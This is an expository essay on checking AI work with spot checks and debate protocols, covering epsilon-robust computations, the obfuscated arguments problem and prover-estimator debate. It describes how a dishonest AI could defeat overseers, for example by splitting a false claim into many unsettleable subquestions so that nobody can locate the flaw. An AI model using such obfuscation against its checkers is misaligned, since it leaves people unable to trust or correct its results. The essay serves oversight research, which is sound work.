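Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show how a person can confirm an AI's result with a few spot checks, even if the AI is dishonest. In their setting, a computation depends on many answers from a source that is trustworthy but expensive to consult, such as human judgement. They call the computation ε-robust if changing at most a fraction ε of the answers never changes its output. If a changed answer leads to different questions later, only the original change counts toward ε.

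One of their protocols has three steps:

1. The AI records every question and answer, and sends the person a short digital fingerprint of the record. After that, it can't alter the record without her noticing.
2. It uses cryptography to prove that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output.
3. The person picks about 2/ε entries at random. The AI reveals them, and she checks them against the trustworthy source.

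If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the chance that her sample contains none of them is at most

(1 − ε)^(2/ε) ≤ e⁻² ≈ 14 percent,

and a larger sample lowers it further. If no more than that fraction are wrong, the output is correct anyway, because the computation is robust. With ε at 1 percent, she needs 200 checks, whether the record has 10,000 answers or 10 million.

A proof in which every step must pass is at the opposite extreme, because a single changed answer can reverse the result. It makes a sound proof fail, and it makes a proof with one flaw pass if the changed answer is the one "no". With 1,000 steps, the computation is robust only if ε is below 1/1,000, so the protocol needs more than 2,000 spot checks, over twice the number of steps. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no protocol of this general kind works for every computation.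 The obstacle is an output that depends on every answer.

They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This doesn't help with the 1,000-step proof, because repetition increases the number of questions as fast as the number of wrong answers the computation can tolerate. Suppose we ask about each step 101 times. Changing 51 answers about a single step can change the result, so the computation tolerates only 50 wrong answers out of 101,000, or about 0.05 percent. The person would need about 4,000 spot checks.

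Computer scientists know how to rewrite a fully formal proof so that a few random checks will probably expose any flaw. But those methods require precise rules for what counts as a valid step, and no such rules exist when a person or a language model is the judge. If the proof is fully formal, Lean can check all of it instead.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

A person doing spot checks doesn't know where to look for a flaw. A second AI that could point to it would save the person a great deal of work. This is the idea behind debate, a proposal from AI safety research in which two AIs narrow down a dispute until a person can judge what is left.

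In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate by having people argue about physics problems. They found that someone defending a wrong answer could often build an argument with a fatal error that an equally able opponent couldn't locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

For example, if 91 were prime, 2⁹⁰ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 91. It leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime, although the calculation doesn't reveal that 91 is 7 × 13. A similar test shows that the 617-digit number RSA-2048 isn't prime, even though its two prime factors are extremely hard to find.

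Suppose an AI claims that RSA-2048, which is the product of two unknown primes, is itself prime. It divides the possible factors, up to the square root, into 1,000 ranges and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, because one range contains the smaller prime. Both the AI and its opponent know this, but neither can identify the false claim without finding that prime. The opponent can only say that each claim has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument, and the person judging can't easily tell the two cases apart.

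Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough that a random search would find a single flaw, or robust enough that it would be wrong only if it had many flaws.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* with a protocol in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and a person judges the last one. The prover's reward increases with the size of the error it correctly identifies.

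For RSA-2048, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 claims a 99.9 percent chance of being true. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so whichever claim it picks is almost certainly true. The estimate is then off by only 0.1 percentage points, and the prover earns almost nothing. The false argument fails even though nobody has found the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always do this well on average, with computing effort not too much greater than the prover's.

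However, an estimator could also use small doubts to defeat a correct argument, so the protocol works for correct arguments only if they are stable. A way of splitting a claim is ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is misjudged with probability at most ε. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. Overturning the claim requires at least a quarter of the favourable studies to be misjudged. If each is misjudged with probability at most ε, the chance of this is at most 4ε, so ρ is 4.

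For a proof with 1,000 necessary steps, ρ is 1,000. This is Boole's bound again, and the proof's total chance of error reaches the bound if no two steps are ever wrong together. An estimator can therefore give every step a 99.9 percent chance of being right and the whole proof a zero percent chance. Those estimates are correct for the argument about RSA-2048, but the estimate for the whole would be too low for a sound proof.

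Splitting the proof in half ten times doesn't help. Each halving has a ρ of 2, so the possible error doubles at every level and is 1,024 times larger after ten. The number of debates needed to train the two AIs grows by the same factor, so this takes no less work than asking about every step.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe choice, and suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use the new protocol for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. Their own paper shows that a proof can go wrong, since the main theorem in an earlier version was incorrect because of how that version defined stability. Three researchers, now listed as authors, found and fixed the mistake.

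### When a person wrote the proof

Obfuscation is much less of a threat to a proof that a person has already written out. Barnes and Christiano point out that we don't need a debate if we can check every step, because we can have the whole argument written down and run a checker over it. They worry about arguments too long to check this way, but a fast checker can answer 1,000 local questions in less than two minutes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid obfuscation similarly, by making the debaters write out the full argument. That is hard for an AI defending a complicated plan, but the author of a proof has already done it.

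A human author also normally has a reason for each step. An author asked why a certain range contains no factor of RSA-2048 could honestly say only that it probably doesn't, and any checker should treat that answer as a gap. People do write arguments whose flaws are hard to find, as Kempe did, but a specialist can settle most individual steps once someone asks the right question. She can check any one of the AI's verdicts but not all of them, so she has to trust most of its approvals.

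The problem returns in full if the AI chooses the decomposition. Suppose a proof wrongly states that a certain 617-digit number is prime. "Is this number prime?" is a good local question, because a short test settles it. But an AI could instead split the possible divisors into 1,000 ranges and ask whether each range is free of divisors of the number. Nobody can settle these questions, and "yes" is the right answer to almost all of them.

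A reply under Barnes and Christiano's post describes the same difficulty for a related method, in which an AI answers a hard question by splitting it up. The decomposition may contain questions the AI can't answer, and people can't always tell such a decomposition from a good one without unpacking all of it. Two sensible rules are to require each new question to be easier to settle than the claim it replaces, and to count a question that nobody can settle as open, even if the checker's answer is yes.

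An AI that writes the questions can also send people far more information than one that only answers them. Rewriting a 60-page proof produces perhaps 180,000 characters, and restricting the verdicts to yes or no doesn't restrict that text. The author could split the proof herself, but that is a lot of work. She could also keep the AI's questions inside the machine, unread, but then she couldn't confirm that they match what she wrote.
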